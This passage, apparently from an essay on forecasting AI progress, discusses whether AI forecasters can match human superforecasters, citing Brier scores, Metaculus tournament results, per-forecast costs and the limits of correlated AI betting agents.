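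Forecasts can be consistent and still wrong, so consistency is not a reliable substitute for accuracy on questions about 2050, however useful one would be. The correlation between the two comes from comparing stronger models with weaker ones, and stronger models are probably better at both arithmetic and forecasting. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to agree with one another, it became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but not on others, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate.

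### Whether AI could fill the empty markets

Early claims that AI could match the best human forecasters didn't hold up. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list the faults in those studies: small samples, questions whose answers were already in a model's training data, and web searches that returned articles from after the event. In a more careful test in summer 2024, the best model they cite had a Brier score of 0.122 (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). The median of a group of ordinary people scored 0.121, and superforecasters scored 0.096.

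By mid-2026, AI forecasters had nearly caught up with the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes systems that guide a standard model through a long research process. In Metaculus' spring tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer tournament, Preseen's AI was 40th, which shows how much luck is involved. According to the post, the best humans and the best AIs are too close to separate, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. One founder said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, though winners are more likely than losers to tell such stories.

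AI forecasters are also cheap. A forecast of whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040 took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, forecasting all 1,024 combinations of answers in a ten-milestone tree once would cost about $8,000. Human forecasters would need months to do the same work. AI forecasters could put a number on every conditional question that people have not forecast.

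Those numbers would probably be about as good as skilled humans' forecasts for milestones due within a year or so, but nobody has evidence that they would be any good for the links between milestones and AGI. Astral Codex Ten predicts that hundreds of AI agents betting on each question will reduce its error to the theoretical minimum. That seems too hopeful if most agents run on the same few models. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even hundreds of agents together are no more accurate than two independent forecasters. The agents would also need money to bet with, and cheap research would not shorten the wait for a payout in 2035.

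AI forecasters might do better outside markets, because a user can ask one what would happen if a government signed a treaty and tell it to ignore whatever the signing would reveal about the pace of AI. FutureSearch, another company in the field, added a feature for such causal questions after reading a draft of the blog's article. Markets can't isolate the causal effect unless decisions are made at random, but no one can grade the AI forecaster's answer.

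The blog's author asked two of these systems how likely the United States and China are to sign a treaty slowing AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He continued to support the campaign for such a treaty, reasoning that the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable. He may be right, since AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. But he admitted it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.
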